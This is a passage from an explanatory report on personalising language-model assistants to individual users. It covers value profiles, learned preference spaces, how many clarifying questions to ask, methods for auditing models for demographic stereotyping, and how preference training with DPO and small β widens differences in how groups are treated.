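Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compare value profiles with demographics and with past ratings by measuring the usable information in each. They train one version of a language model to predict ratings from the text alone, and another that also receives information about the rater. Both versions assign a probability to each possible rating of a new text by a new rater. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the rating the person chose. Usable information is how much lower the average penalty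 is for the version that receives information about the rater, so it excludes any information the model can't use.

In the first example, where 60% of older users and 40% of younger ones favour taking a parent in, the average penalty is 0.693 without the label and 0.673 with it, so the label's usable information is 0.02. If a past answer let the model predict the choice with 90% confidence, and the model was right 90% of the time, the penalty would fall to 0.325. That answer would contain about 18 times as much usable information as the label.

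Past ratings had the most usable information in the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgments. Profiles that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from those ratings kept over 70% of it. Demographics generally added little, except in OpinionQA, where political affiliation was highly predictive and demographics contained more usable information than the profiles. This fits the finding that group membership best predicts answers to questions about which political side someone is on. Combining a profile with demographics generally gave the best results, so demographics can still help a little when the profile is imperfect. The study also included chat preferences from PRISM, which are closest to what an assistant needs, but that dataset was too small for a firm comparison.

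A readable profile is easier for a person to edit than raw ratings, an advantage that the measure doesn't capture. The woman could open hers, find the sentence "places great weight on family tradition" and delete it, but she could do much less with a list of 200 ratings. Some developers may think this advantage is worth losing up to 30% of the usable information.

Sorensen and colleagues also used the profiles to form groups. An algorithm tried 100 profiles, kept a small number that together predicted everyone's ratings best, and assigned each person to the profile that best fitted their past ratings. Two groups preserved 60% of the usable information about judgments of toxicity and 51% in OpinionQA. With eight groups, predictions in both datasets were roughly as good as with a separate profile for each person. The groups also predicted ratings better than the best demographic grouping of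 similar size. In the other two large datasets, grouping preserved less of the information, but at least a fifth.

The group mean in the shrinkage formula can therefore come from people who have answered similar questions the same way, whatever their age or country. Jiang and colleagues found the same thing in the World Values Survey, where the majority view among the people with the most similar past answers correctly predicted a person's answer 73.7% of the time. Such groups can't help with a person's first message, because it takes a few answers to assign someone to a group. After that, they are probably a better starting point than a demographic label.

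### Writing answers to fit a profile

An assistant has to predict a person's views and also write something that reflects them. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested how well a model does the writing when given different information about the user. Each value profile came from a 57-item questionnaire that scores 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and concern for others, relative to the person's average. Llama 3.1 8B then gave advice on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict.

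The main idea is to select the values that matter for each question. A language model rates each value's relevance to the question as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the program multiplies this rating by the user's score for that value. Suppose the woman scores +1.0 on independence, +0.6 on caring for people close to her and −0.9 on tradition, and all three are fully relevant to her father's care. The program would prompt the model to emphasise the first two and give less weight to tradition. The prompt would leave out her views on wealth and the environment.

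The table gives the rank correlation between the user's values and the values expressed in the answer, where 1 means the same order of priority and 0 means no relation. It also gives a rating of how well the answer's reasoning supports its recommendation.

| What the model received | Rank correlation with the user's values | Logical quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
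| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Values relevant to the question | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values, with fine-tuning to express them | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Demographics barely helped. The full profile helped considerably, and selecting a few relevant values from it helped more, much as selecting relevant opinions did for Hwang and colleagues. The order was the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without fine-tuning: 0.064 with no information about the person, 0.067 with demographics, 0.214 with the full profile and 0.354 with the relevant values.

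There are several reasons to doubt the sizes of these gains. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose 152 of 959 profiles to be as different from one another as possible. This covers unusual people well, but demographics would probably do somewhat better on a random sample. GPT-4o mini judged which values each answer expressed, and its ratings correlated at only 0.48 with people's. When people compared answers, they rated the targeted values at 4.44 in ordinary answers and 4.62 in answers written to express those values, on a six-point scale. The difference was statistically significant, but few users would notice it.

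An answer also scores higher on the metric for expressing the user's profile. The metric doesn't measure whether she would agree with the recommendation, or whether following it would turn out well. An answer that flatters her love of independence and omits the cost of a care home could score highly. The decline in logical quality may be a sign of this problem, although people rated the fine-tuned answers higher than the model did (3.88 compared with 3.41).

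Personalisation also worked unevenly, and was weakest for people who give most weight to power, status and achievement, perhaps because training makes assistants cautious and considerate by default. A system can have an accurate profile of such a person and still write answers that suit somebody else, and asking more questions about the person's values wouldn't fix this.

### Learning a user's position in a space of preferences

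Another approach represents each user as a short list of numbers instead of in words. Researchers call the space of these lists a latent preference space, because its dimensions are learned from many people's choices during training rather than defined in advance.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one version, LoRe, which Bose and colleagues introduced in 2025. LoRe scores each answer on several shared directions, rather than giving it one score for everybody, and each user has a weight for each direction. The user's reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores. Suppose, for simplicity, that one direction corresponds to family duty and another to independence. An answer that recommends taking the father in scores (2, 0), and one that recommends a care home scores (0, 2). A user with weights of 0.3 for family duty and 0.7 for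 independence gives them rewards of 0.6 and 1.4. The Bradley–Terry model converts this difference of 0.8 into a 69% chance that she prefers the care home answer.

Learning the directions takes a lot of data from many users, but a new user then has to make only enough choices to estimate a handful of weights. Neither step uses the labels. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) estimates the weights from a user's choices between pairs of answers and penalises large weights, which is also a form of shrinkage. The penalty pulls a new user's weights towards zero, and so pulls the prediction towards no preference between any two answers. A developer who trusted group data could pull the weights towards the group's average instead.

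After each choice, their method also selects the next pair of answers to show the user. It picks a pair for which the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights most affects the predicted preference. In their tests, 15 pairs chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

Shenfeld and colleagues tried the system on 28 volunteers. After each volunteer had made 15 comparisons, they preferred its personalised answers to GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time, give or take about ten points. This is encouraging, though the sample was small. Most of the other tests used language models to simulate users. The simulated users had tidy preferences, such as always liking short answers, which were probably easier to learn than those of real people.

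*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that also estimates the uncertainty about each user. It represents the user as a bell curve in the preference space. Each choice she makes gives a rough estimate of her position, and the method averages these estimates, giving more weight to the precise ones, on the same principle as the shrinkage formula. The curve narrows as she makes more choices.

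On artificial users with very diverse preferences, this method predicted 95.3% of choices correctly, compared with 90.4% for a single reward model shared by everyone. On the real people in PRISM, it predicted 61.8% correctly, compared with 60.1% for the shared model. Two other personalised methods, one of them LoRe, did no better on PRISM than the shared model. These results could improve, since PRISM has fewer than six conversations per person on average and the reward model was very small. Still, published results on simulated users are probably a poor guide to how much personalisation will help real ones.

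The method's uncertainty estimate may be more useful than its extra accuracy. On PRISM, its stated probabilities differed from how often it was right by an average of 2.7 points, compared with 8.4 for the shared model. An assistant can use well-calibrated probabilities to decide whether to commit to an answer or ask another question. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a related safeguard, in which the reward model relies less on its representation of a user when that representation is uncertain, and so behaves more like the model without personalisation.

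### How many questions to ask

Each further answer improves the estimate less than the one before. In the worked example, the typical error of the estimate is 1.0 with no answers, 0.82 with one, 0.58 with four, 0.41 with ten and 0.30 with twenty. How many answers are enough depends on how close the person is to the point where the advice would change.

Suppose the assistant would lean towards taking the father in if the woman's true preference is above 5, and towards the care home if it is below. After one answer of 2, the estimate is 4, and there is still about an 11% chance that her true preference is above 5. After a second answer of 2, the chance is about 2%, and asking more would be a nuisance. If another person's answers average 4.5, there is still a 7% chance after twenty answers that her true preference is above 5. More questions would then be a poor use of time, and the assistant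 should explain both options and let her choose.

For a single decision, two or three questions that bear directly on it therefore seem a reasonable start. The finding by Hwang and colleagues that three relevant opinions did nearly as well as eight points the same way. For general preferences about how answers should read, Shenfeld and colleagues needed 10 to 20 comparisons, and only because their method chose them well. Few people will sit through 20 comparisons before using an assistant, so most of this evidence would have to come from ordinary use. (The user should know that the system is keeping it.)

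These numbers apply only if the questions are informative. "Would you still want to live with your father if it meant giving up your job?" is informative because it addresses the trade-off directly. Developers can estimate t² and s² for a candidate question with a test–retest survey of a few hundred people. The scatter between a person's two answers gives s², and the remaining variation between people in the same group gives t².

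### When to drop the label

A developer can find the point at which a group label stops helping by testing the system on people whose preferences are already known. The developer gives the system none of a person's answers, then one, two, four, eight and so on, and each time compares its errors with and without the label. The developer should drop the label once the difference is too small to matter. For predicting survey answers, results from Wang, Shan and Ku suggest that this point usually comes by about eight answers, and probably sooner when those answers bear directly on the question.

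Dropping the label also reduces what the system reveals about people. In one of the surveys that Wang, Shan and Ku used, eight answers alone singled out 18% of respondents. Adding four demographic fields raised this to 90%.

The developer should run the test separately for each kind of question. Political affiliation may keep helping with political questions for a long time, as it did in OpinionQA. A user with a long history can also raise a subject she has never mentioned, leaving the developer with no relevant evidence from her. The group estimate could be useful again at that point, but asking her a question would be much more informative.

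## Testing a model for stereotyping

A developer who decides to keep a group label should also test how the model uses it. Average error can fall even while the model starts treating the woman with the ageing father as a typical older person, or as a caricature of one. People call all of this stereotyping, but it covers three faults, and a model can have any of them without the others:

- Compression: the model's answers for members of one group differ less than the members do.
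- Exaggeration: its answers for two groups differ more than the groups do.
- Rigidity: its answers stay close to the group's even when a person's own evidence contradicts the label.

### A measure for each fault

Suppose older users average 5 on the scale of duty to a parent and younger users average 3. Within each group, the standard deviation (roughly, a typical member's distance from the average) is 1. The developer uses a model to estimate the preferences of several hundred real users from their profiles. The estimates average 5.5 for older users and 2.5 for younger ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group.

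The variance ratio detects compression. It is the spread of the model's answers within a group divided by the spread of the members' own answers. Researchers often calculate it from standard deviations, despite the name. Here it is 0.5/1 = 0.5, so the model makes older users look half as varied as they are. To detect exaggeration, the developer divides the gap between the model's averages for the two groups by the real gap, which gives 3/2 = 1.5.

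To test for rigidity, the developer runs the model a second time, adding some of each person's own answers to the input. In the earlier shrinkage example, the woman's group averaged 5, but her own four answers averaged 2, which lowered the best estimate for her to 3. A model that starts at 5 should therefore move down two points. If it moves only to 4.5, it has made a quarter of the needed adjustment. The developer can average this fraction over many people whose answers contradict their group's.

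A low variance ratio is a fault only if the model is meant to represent a group. The city council needs the right proportion of dissenters, so it needs a ratio near 1. A system that guesses one person's preference should keep its predictions close to the average when it has little evidence, because this makes them more accurate. For the best possible predictions, the ratio of standard deviations equals the square root of R². If the labels explain 15% of the variance, the ideal ratio is 0.39, and if they explain 4%, it is 0.2. If a model has only a few weak labels and still reaches a ratio of 1, its predictions include differences between people that the labels don't support.

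The answer format can also cause exaggeration. In the first example, a model that has to name one option per person should pick "take the parent in" for every older user and for no younger user. The gap between the groups is then 100 points instead of 20, a ratio of 5, although every guess is the best one available. Asking for probabilities avoids this problem.

### Closeness to the group centre

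*Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a profile makes models treat users as individuals or as examples of their group. The researchers took 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and 55 of its questions, five from each of 11 subject areas. Seven models answered the questions with no information about the respondent, and again with a profile listing attributes such as age, education, occupation and continent. The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between a model's 55 answers and the respondent's own, averaged over all respondents.

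Zhong and colleagues' main measure of stereotyping is the homogenisation rate, the share of respondents for whom the model's answers were nearer to the group centre than the respondent's own answers were. The group centre is the median answer to each question within a group, such as people of the same age group. They averaged the rate over six attributes.

| Model | Accuracy, no information | Accuracy, profile | Accuracy, career / investment conversation | Homogenisation rate, profile | Homogenisation rate, conversation |
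|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.486 / 0.500 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.527 / 0.552 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.593 / 0.577 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.575 / 0.587 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 / 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.539 / 0.574 | 80.8% | 32.4% |
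| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.603 / 0.595 | 83.2% | 71.7% |

Profiles raised accuracy for five of the seven models. All five had homogenisation rates above the human baseline of 50% used in the study, and the highest was 83.2%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve accuracy by replacing individuals with group prototypes.

The accuracy gains are real gains in matching individuals, since the researchers compared each model's answers with that respondent's own. The correlations may be inflated, though. Some questions have four options and others ten, so unless the researchers first put the answers on a common scale, anybody's answers would correlate to some extent. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing conditions than for judging how well a model knows people. Treating 50% as the rate that a good system should have is doubtful.

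That baseline is the rate we get when one member of a group stands in for another. If we draw two people at random from the same group, each is equally likely to be nearer the centre, so the rate has to be about 50%. But a random group member's answers are a poor prediction of another member's. In the first example, they were right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for the majority view.

The best guess from a label alone is the group centre, and a model that always guessed it would have a homogenisation rate of nearly 100%. Individual evidence doesn't necessarily lower the rate. After the woman's four answers, the best estimate for her is 3, which is still nearer to her group's 5 than her own 2 is, so an accurate system would count as having homogenised her. Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest rate in the table, but it is also the least accurate model with a profile, and its answers are far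 from the group centre because they are far from nearly everybody's.

Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times and recalculated the rate each time. For the five models that gained accuracy, the real rate was higher than at least 95% of the shuffled rates on all six attributes. This is good evidence that the models respond to a person's group and don't just give middling answers to everyone, but it doesn't show that the effect is large. GPT-5.1's rates averaged 5.4 standard deviations above the shuffled ones, but with 1,000 respondents one standard deviation is probably no more than about 1.6 points, so the difference would be less than ten points. If so, most of the gap between 50% and 80.8% comes from answers near the middle of opinion in general and has little to do with demographic groups.

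The last two columns for accuracy and homogenisation come from a further test, in which a five-turn conversation about careers or investments replaced the profile. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, and every other model's rate also fell. Zhong and colleagues describe this as partly reversing the stereotyping. But GPT-5.1's accuracy also fell, from 0.613 to 0.539 with career conversations and 0.574 with investment ones, both below the 0.584 it scored with no information. Its answers had moved away from the group centre without getting closer to the person's own. Qwen2.5 72B, which stayed closest to the group centre, was the most accurate model after both kinds of conversation.

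The way the researchers made the conversations probably explains this. GPT-5 wrote the users' messages from the demographic profiles, so anything the messages added to those profiles had no connection to the real respondents' values. In one conversation, a 57-year-old clerical worker in Serbia asks which short courses would raise his pay fastest. Nothing he says could reveal whether the real respondent trusts the government or believes in God. The conversations could add noise to the predictions, but they contained hardly any evidence about individual respondents.

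When the career conversations were shortened, GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five, although users added only about 80 words between the third turn and the fifth. DeepSeek-V3's rate fell more gradually, and Qwen2.5 72B's barely fell after the first turn. GPT-5.1's abrupt drop doesn't look like the effect of gradually accumulating information about the user. Zhong and colleagues also ran four models on 80 real conversations from PRISM, and three of them gave answers significantly further from the group centres than they had with profiles. This test again measured distance from the centre, not how closely the answers matched the people who had the conversations.

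In another small test, Zhong and colleagues added statements based on the respondent's own survey answers to the profile, such as that the person strongly values family. GPT-5.1's homogenisation rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%. They see a risk that such statements act as demographic fingerprints, but call the result preliminary because they tested one model and left the profile in the prompt. It seems at least as plausible that the statements improved the model's predictions, since true information about a person should do so, and good predictions are usually nearer to the centre than the person is. Deciding between these explanations would require the model's accuracy, which they don't report for this test.

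Their other measures are more useful and show why compression and exaggeration need separate tests. With profiles, GPT-5.1 had a variance ratio of 0.554 and a gap ratio of 0.951, so it compressed groups without exaggerating the differences between them. QwQ 32B had ratios of 1.037 and 1.770, so it exaggerated without compressing. By the square-root rule, GPT-5.1's 0.554 would suit labels that explain about 31% of the variance. Labels explained far less in Hu and Collier's annotation datasets, at most 10.6% of all the variance and 15% of the disagreement about the same text. GPT-5.1's answers therefore probably vary too little to represent a group and too much to be good guesses about individuals.

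### Does the label move answers by the right amount?

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether a label changes a model's answers by as much as the group actually differs, which is closer to what a developer needs to know. They had 23 open models rate how offensive, polite or intimate 7,210 texts were. They used the probabilities each model assigned to all five possible ratings, rather than a single rating. They then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which each step of the five-point scale is worth 0.25.

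Black annotators rated comments 0.052 more offensive than annotators did overall, about a fifth of a step. Adding a Black annotator's label to the prompt raised the ratings of instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training to follow requests, by 0.080. Women's ratings differed from the overall average by only 0.003, but the label for women raised the models' ratings by 0.039. Both labels changed the models' ratings by more than the group's own ratings differed from the average, and the excess was larger for women.

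These figures compare a label with no label, so they combine what the model has learned about the group with any general effect of adding a profile. The general effect can be large. Without labels, the models rated the politeness of emails at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58, and labels tended to raise the models' ratings whichever group they named. Subtracting one label's effect from another's removes the part they share, and the table does this for the instruction-tuned models. The gaps are approximate because the groups did not all rate exactly the same texts.

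| Task | Groups compared | Real gap | Gap in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black minus White | 0.070 | 0.106 |
| Offensiveness | Asian minus White | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Offensiveness | Women minus men | −0.003 | 0.043 |
| Politeness | Black minus White | 0.029 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | Asian minus White | −0.026 | −0.022 |
| Politeness | Women minus men | −0.004 | −0.011 |
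| Intimacy | Black minus White | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| Intimacy | Asian minus White | −0.030 | 0.018 |
| Intimacy | Women minus men | 0.029 | 0.014 |

The models clearly exaggerated group differences only for offensiveness. For intimacy, they reproduced the gap between Black and White annotators almost exactly and halved the gap between women and men. They got the direction of three differences wrong, although one of these, between women and men on offensiveness, was close to zero in the human ratings. This comparison changes the Asian result for politeness most. Occhipinti and colleagues count that result as an error because Asian annotators gave below-average ratings, while the label raised the models' ratings. But the label for White annotators raised them even more, so the models got the gap between the two groups about right.

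The gap ratio can also mislead when groups hardly differ. For offensiveness, dividing 0.043 by the real gap between women and men, −0.003, gives about −14. That looks alarming, but the ratio is large mostly because the real gap is close to zero. In such cases, a developer should report the two gaps themselves.

### Which groups lose

Occhipinti and colleagues also scored, from 0 to 1, how well a model's spread of ratings matched each group's with and without the label. On the offensiveness task, adding the label lowered the score of instruction-tuned models by 0.074 for Black annotators, by 0.035 for Asian annotators and for women, and by 0.087 for Black women. Over all three tasks, the score rose for White annotators and for men but fell by 0.033 for Black annotators, so a developer who added the label to better represent Black users would have made the model less representative of them.

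The average over all groups was close to zero, so a developer who looked only at the average would have concluded the labels were harmless. The losses also depended on the task. For intimacy, Black annotators were the only group with a reliable loss (0.018), and for politeness, no minority group had a loss.

The pattern was different for base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Over the three tasks, labels improved their match with every group. This makes instruction tuning a likely source of the uneven effects, and training on group averages can widen the differences between groups. The improvement is poor evidence that base models understand groups better, because they started out rating comments as too offensive and labels tended to lower their ratings towards the human average. Across models and profiles, the more a label raised offensiveness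 ratings, the worse the match became, with a correlation of −0.93.

The same thing happened in reverse with politeness. The models' ratings started too low, so a label that raised them usually improved the match, but only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed. Improved accuracy after adding a label is therefore weak evidence that the model has any accurate information about the group. Switching to a base model wouldn't solve the problem either. Without labels, base models scored 0.077 lower on average than instruction-tuned ones, and adding labels raised their scores by only 0.014.

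Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but model size was almost uncorrelated with how much labels helped (0.016). A prompt format that works well in one test can still do harm in another. When the researchers changed the prompt to the interview format that Lutz and colleagues had found most accurate for one of their models, labels reduced the instruction-tuned models' match with all 16 groups.

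The human data behind these results are sparse. Each text had only about six ratings, and many had just one from a Black or Asian annotator, which is a very noisy estimate of how a group would react. Averaging over thousands of texts removes much of this noise, and when Occhipinti and colleagues repeatedly resampled annotators and models, the loss for Black annotators stayed between 0.020 and 0.048 in 95% of the samples. The direction of the loss therefore seems fairly reliable, at least for these English-language tasks. The exact size of the exaggeration is less certain, because only 251 people rated offensiveness and a few unusually sensitive Black annotators could shift the 0.052 noticeably. The researchers also dropped rare categories, including Hispanic and non-binary annotators, so the test couldn't cover some of the groups that models may have the least information about.

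### Stereotypes as exaggerated differences

Errors like these would be easier to anticipate if they followed a pattern. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, proposed one for human beliefs, building on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. On their account, people judge a group by the traits that distinguish it from other groups, even if those traits aren't very common in it. How distinctive a trait is depends on a ratio:

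P(trait given group) / P(trait given others)

Floridians have a reputation for being old because people over 65 are more common in Florida than in the rest of the United States. But only about 17% of Floridians are over 65, and the largest share are aged 19 to 44.

In the model, a person knows the true share of each trait but overweights the distinctive ones when making a judgment. One version multiplies each true share by its ratio raised to a power θ, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If θ is 0, beliefs are accurate. If θ is 1, and 10% of Irish people have red hair compared with 2% of everyone else, the calculation goes like this:

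1. The ratio for red hair is 0.10/0.02 = 5, and the ratio for other hair colours is 0.90/0.98 = 0.92.
2. The weighted shares are 0.10 × 5 = 0.50 and 0.90 × 0.92 = 0.83.
3. The believed share of red hair is 0.50/(0.50 + 0.83), or about 38%.

The same calculation raises the share of older users who would take a parent in from 60% to 77%, and lowers the share of younger users from 40% to 23%. The gap grows from 20 points to 54, but older users are still correctly identified as the group more likely to do so. Bordalo and colleagues call this a "kernel of truth". They prove that beliefs exaggerate the difference between two groups' averages whenever the ratio rises or falls steadily along the scale.

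Because the ratio includes a comparison group, changing that group should change people's beliefs even if the group they are judging stays the same. Bordalo and colleagues tested this by showing 301 people a picture of 25 cartoon girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, beside 25 cartoon boys. When the boys wore the same mix of colours, 35% of participants wrongly named the rarer colour as the more common one. When the researchers replaced the boys' green shirts with blue ones, green became distinctive of girls and blue of boys, and the figure rose to 46%. Results varied between experiments of this kind, but five of six samples showed an effect in the predicted direction.

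A developer can apply the same idea to a language model by asking it how older people would answer a question, then asking again with younger people as a comparison. If the model's estimate for older people changes, it depends partly on the comparison. Developers should also check options that few people choose but that one group chooses much more often than another, since the theory predicts the largest relative errors there.

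The theory has limits even for people. Bordalo and colleagues note that many studies have found people's beliefs about race and gender to be roughly accurate, while the evidence for exaggeration is stronger for age and politics. The theory cannot explain all the errors that Occhipinti and colleagues found. If women and men rate offensiveness the same way, no rating is distinctive of women and the theory predicts no gap, yet the models produced one. It also does not explain why the models reversed the difference between Black and White annotators on politeness.

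In the working-paper version, Bordalo and colleagues conclude that people with stereotyped beliefs overreact to information that confirms the stereotype and ignore information that contradicts it. A developer can test a model for this asymmetry. If the group average is 5 and four answers averaging 8 raise the estimate to 7, four averaging 2 should lower it to 3. A model that raises its estimate to 7 for a user who fits the image of a dutiful older person, but lowers it only to 4.5 for the woman with the ageing father, is giving more weight to evidence that fits its stereotype.

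### A test on political parties

Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, tested whether six models exaggerate the differences between American political parties. They used ten questions from a long-running election survey, on topics such as whether the government or private insurance should cover medical costs. The models had to say where each party stands. The researchers compared these answers with where the parties' supporters placed themselves, and with where people taking the survey placed the parties. The measure of exaggeration, γ, comes from the equation:

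predicted Republican average = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

Suppose Republicans really average 4.5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3.5. With a γ of 0, the prediction for Republicans would be correct, at 4.5. People in the survey had an average γ of 0.44, which would exaggerate the prediction to 4.94. Every model exaggerated more than that, with γ values from 0.59 to 1.66, which would give predictions from 5.09 to 6.16.

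Some of the apparent exaggeration may be accurate, because the question asks where a party stands, and a party's leaders and platform can be further from the centre than its average supporter. People and models answered the same question, though, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone. The results also varied greatly between questions, and for half of the models the standard deviation of γ was larger than its average. On a separate questionnaire about moral values, γ was lower for five of the six models and negative for one.

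Jeoung and colleagues also tested whether the errors are larger for more distinctive answers, as the theory of Bordalo and colleagues predicts. Most of the estimates were positive, but the standard deviations were often several times as large as the estimates themselves, and for two models the estimate for Republicans was negative. There is fairly good evidence that these models, which are now old, exaggerated political differences, but only weak evidence that they did so for the reason the theory gives.

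The researchers tried some simple remedies, such as explaining the bias to the model before asking the question. They scored how heavily a model favoured the most distinctive answer, relative to how common that answer really was. People's real answers scored 18. The explanation cut GPT-4's score from 115 to 27 and raised Llama 3 8B's from 11 to 17, bringing both closer to the real figure. As with the homogenisation rate, a lower score isn't always better, so developers should check whether a remedy brings the model's answers closer to people's.

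### What numerical scores miss

All these measures need answers on a scale, but an assistant mostly writes text. It could recommend the right option to the woman and still fill its advice with remarks about how much tradition must mean to someone her age.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested four language models for stereotyping in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They recruited 3,200 people and tested 16 identities, including Black women, baby boomers and people with impaired vision. For each question, they collected answers from members of a group, outsiders imitating a member, and the models prompted to be a member. They measured whether the models' answers were more like the members' or the outsiders'. The models date from mid-2023, so the results describe old systems, but the method would work on any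 model.

On a question about what it is like to belong to the group, each identity had 24 comparisons, one for each of four models on each of six measures of similarity. The models' text was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two questions where identity is relevant but doesn't determine the answer, including one about immigration, the same was true of 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 for people with impaired vision. The effect did not appear when the task was only to judge or label a text, so a test that relies on ratings could miss the problem.

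When prompted to discuss immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 generated an answer about not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border. Even if the political opinion that followed had perfectly matched a survey of people with impaired vision, the answer would still have been a caricature.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue that models portray groups as outsiders see them because of the training data. People seldom state their own group when they write online, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders. The researchers also expect models to understate the differences within a group, because training rewards the most probable text, which works against less common views. For example, a model may write about women in general and leave out how Black women's experience differs from White women's.

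They found that two changes reduce these problems without removing them. One is replacing the label with a name that people associate with the group, which often brought the answers for Black men and Black women closer to what members wrote. The other is raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. This makes the answers more varied, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the views that members hold. A developer who relied on the variance ratio alone could miss this, because random noise also brings the ratio closer to 1.

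### An audit for developers

A developer can check for all three faults with one set of human answers and a few runs of the model:

1. Decide whether the model is to represent groups or to guess about individuals, since the right amount of compression differs.
2. Survey a few hundred people in each group, on questions like those that users will ask. Record their labels, and include some questions on which the groups agree. Keep these answers out of the model's training and prompts, apart from the few that step 3 uses as evidence.
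3. Run the model on each person with no label, with the true label, with someone else's label, and with the true label plus a few of the person's own answers. Ask for probabilities where possible.
4. If the model represents groups, compare its spread of answers and its gaps between groups with the real ones, separately for each question. When a real gap is close to zero, compare the gaps directly and don't calculate a ratio.
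5. If the model guesses about individuals, compare its error using the true label with its error using no label and using the wrong label. If a wrong label helps as much as the right one, the improvement has nothing to do with the group. Also compare the model with a simple rule that always answers with the group centre.
6. Report the errors for each group, and separately for the people furthest from their group's centre. Drop the label for any group whose errors it increases.
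7. Among people whose own answers contradict their label, measure how far the model moves as a fraction of how far it should. Then do the same for people whose answers fit the label.
8. Ask members of each group to read a sample of the written answers and mark anything that sounds like an outsider's idea of them.

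## How training on group averages can widen group differences

A system that estimates two groups' preferences perfectly can still greatly exaggerate the difference between them in how it treats them. In the first example, 60% of older users and 40% of younger users favour option X. If the system gives everyone the option that most of their group favours, all older users get X and no younger users do, so a 20-point difference in preference becomes a 100-point difference in treatment.

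### What the wider gap buys

Recommending X in proportion to each group's preferences, to a random 60% of older users and 40% of younger ones, would keep the gap in treatment at 20 points but cut accuracy from 60% to 52%. For these groups, any mixture of the two policies has an accuracy of 50% plus a tenth of the gap in treatment, so each extra point of accuracy widens the gap by ten points.

Recommending in proportion also spreads the mistakes across all older users, rather than leaving them all with those who don't favour X. Accuracy falls from 100% to 60% for older users who favour X and rises from 0% to 40% for those who don't. Overall accuracy falls because more older users favour X.

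### How training favours the likelier option

A developer may never decide that a model should always choose the likelier option, because ordinary preference training already pushes it that way. Training rewards answers that people prefer and penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, give the standard formula for the trained model's behaviour. If the original model would give two answers equally often, the formula reduces to:

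odds that the model gives X = (odds that the group prefers X)^(1/β)

For older users, the odds of preferring X are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. When β is 1, the trained model keeps those odds and gives X 60% of the time. When β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The table shows the formula's results for both groups, assuming the model receives the group label as input.

| β | Older users told X | Younger users told X | Gap in treatment | Users who get the option they favour |
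|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 52.0% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 53.8% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% | 77 points | 57.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 97 points | 59.7% |

In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün (2026) used a β of 0.1 to train a model on the preferences of a simulated population, so the last row is not an extreme setting.

In practice, training can favour the winning answer even more than the formula predicts. Ramesh and colleagues note that under direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, the penalty tends to lose its effect, so the model always gives the winning answer. This can easily happen when each comparison appears in the data only once. A single rater's choice then counts as unanimous support, and training treats a question that splits raters 60/40 the same as one that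 splits them 99/1.

Switching to a different algorithm won't help if the developer's aim is to maximise average welfare. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that the model with the highest average welfare always picks the option that the average preference favours, unless the two options tie. The proof assumes that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Average welfare rises in a straight line with the probability of giving the option that is better on average, so it is highest when that probability is 100%.

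### When the system learns from its own recommendations

So far, we have assumed that users' preferences stay fixed. But recommendations can change what people prefer, and later versions of the system may learn from the changed preferences.

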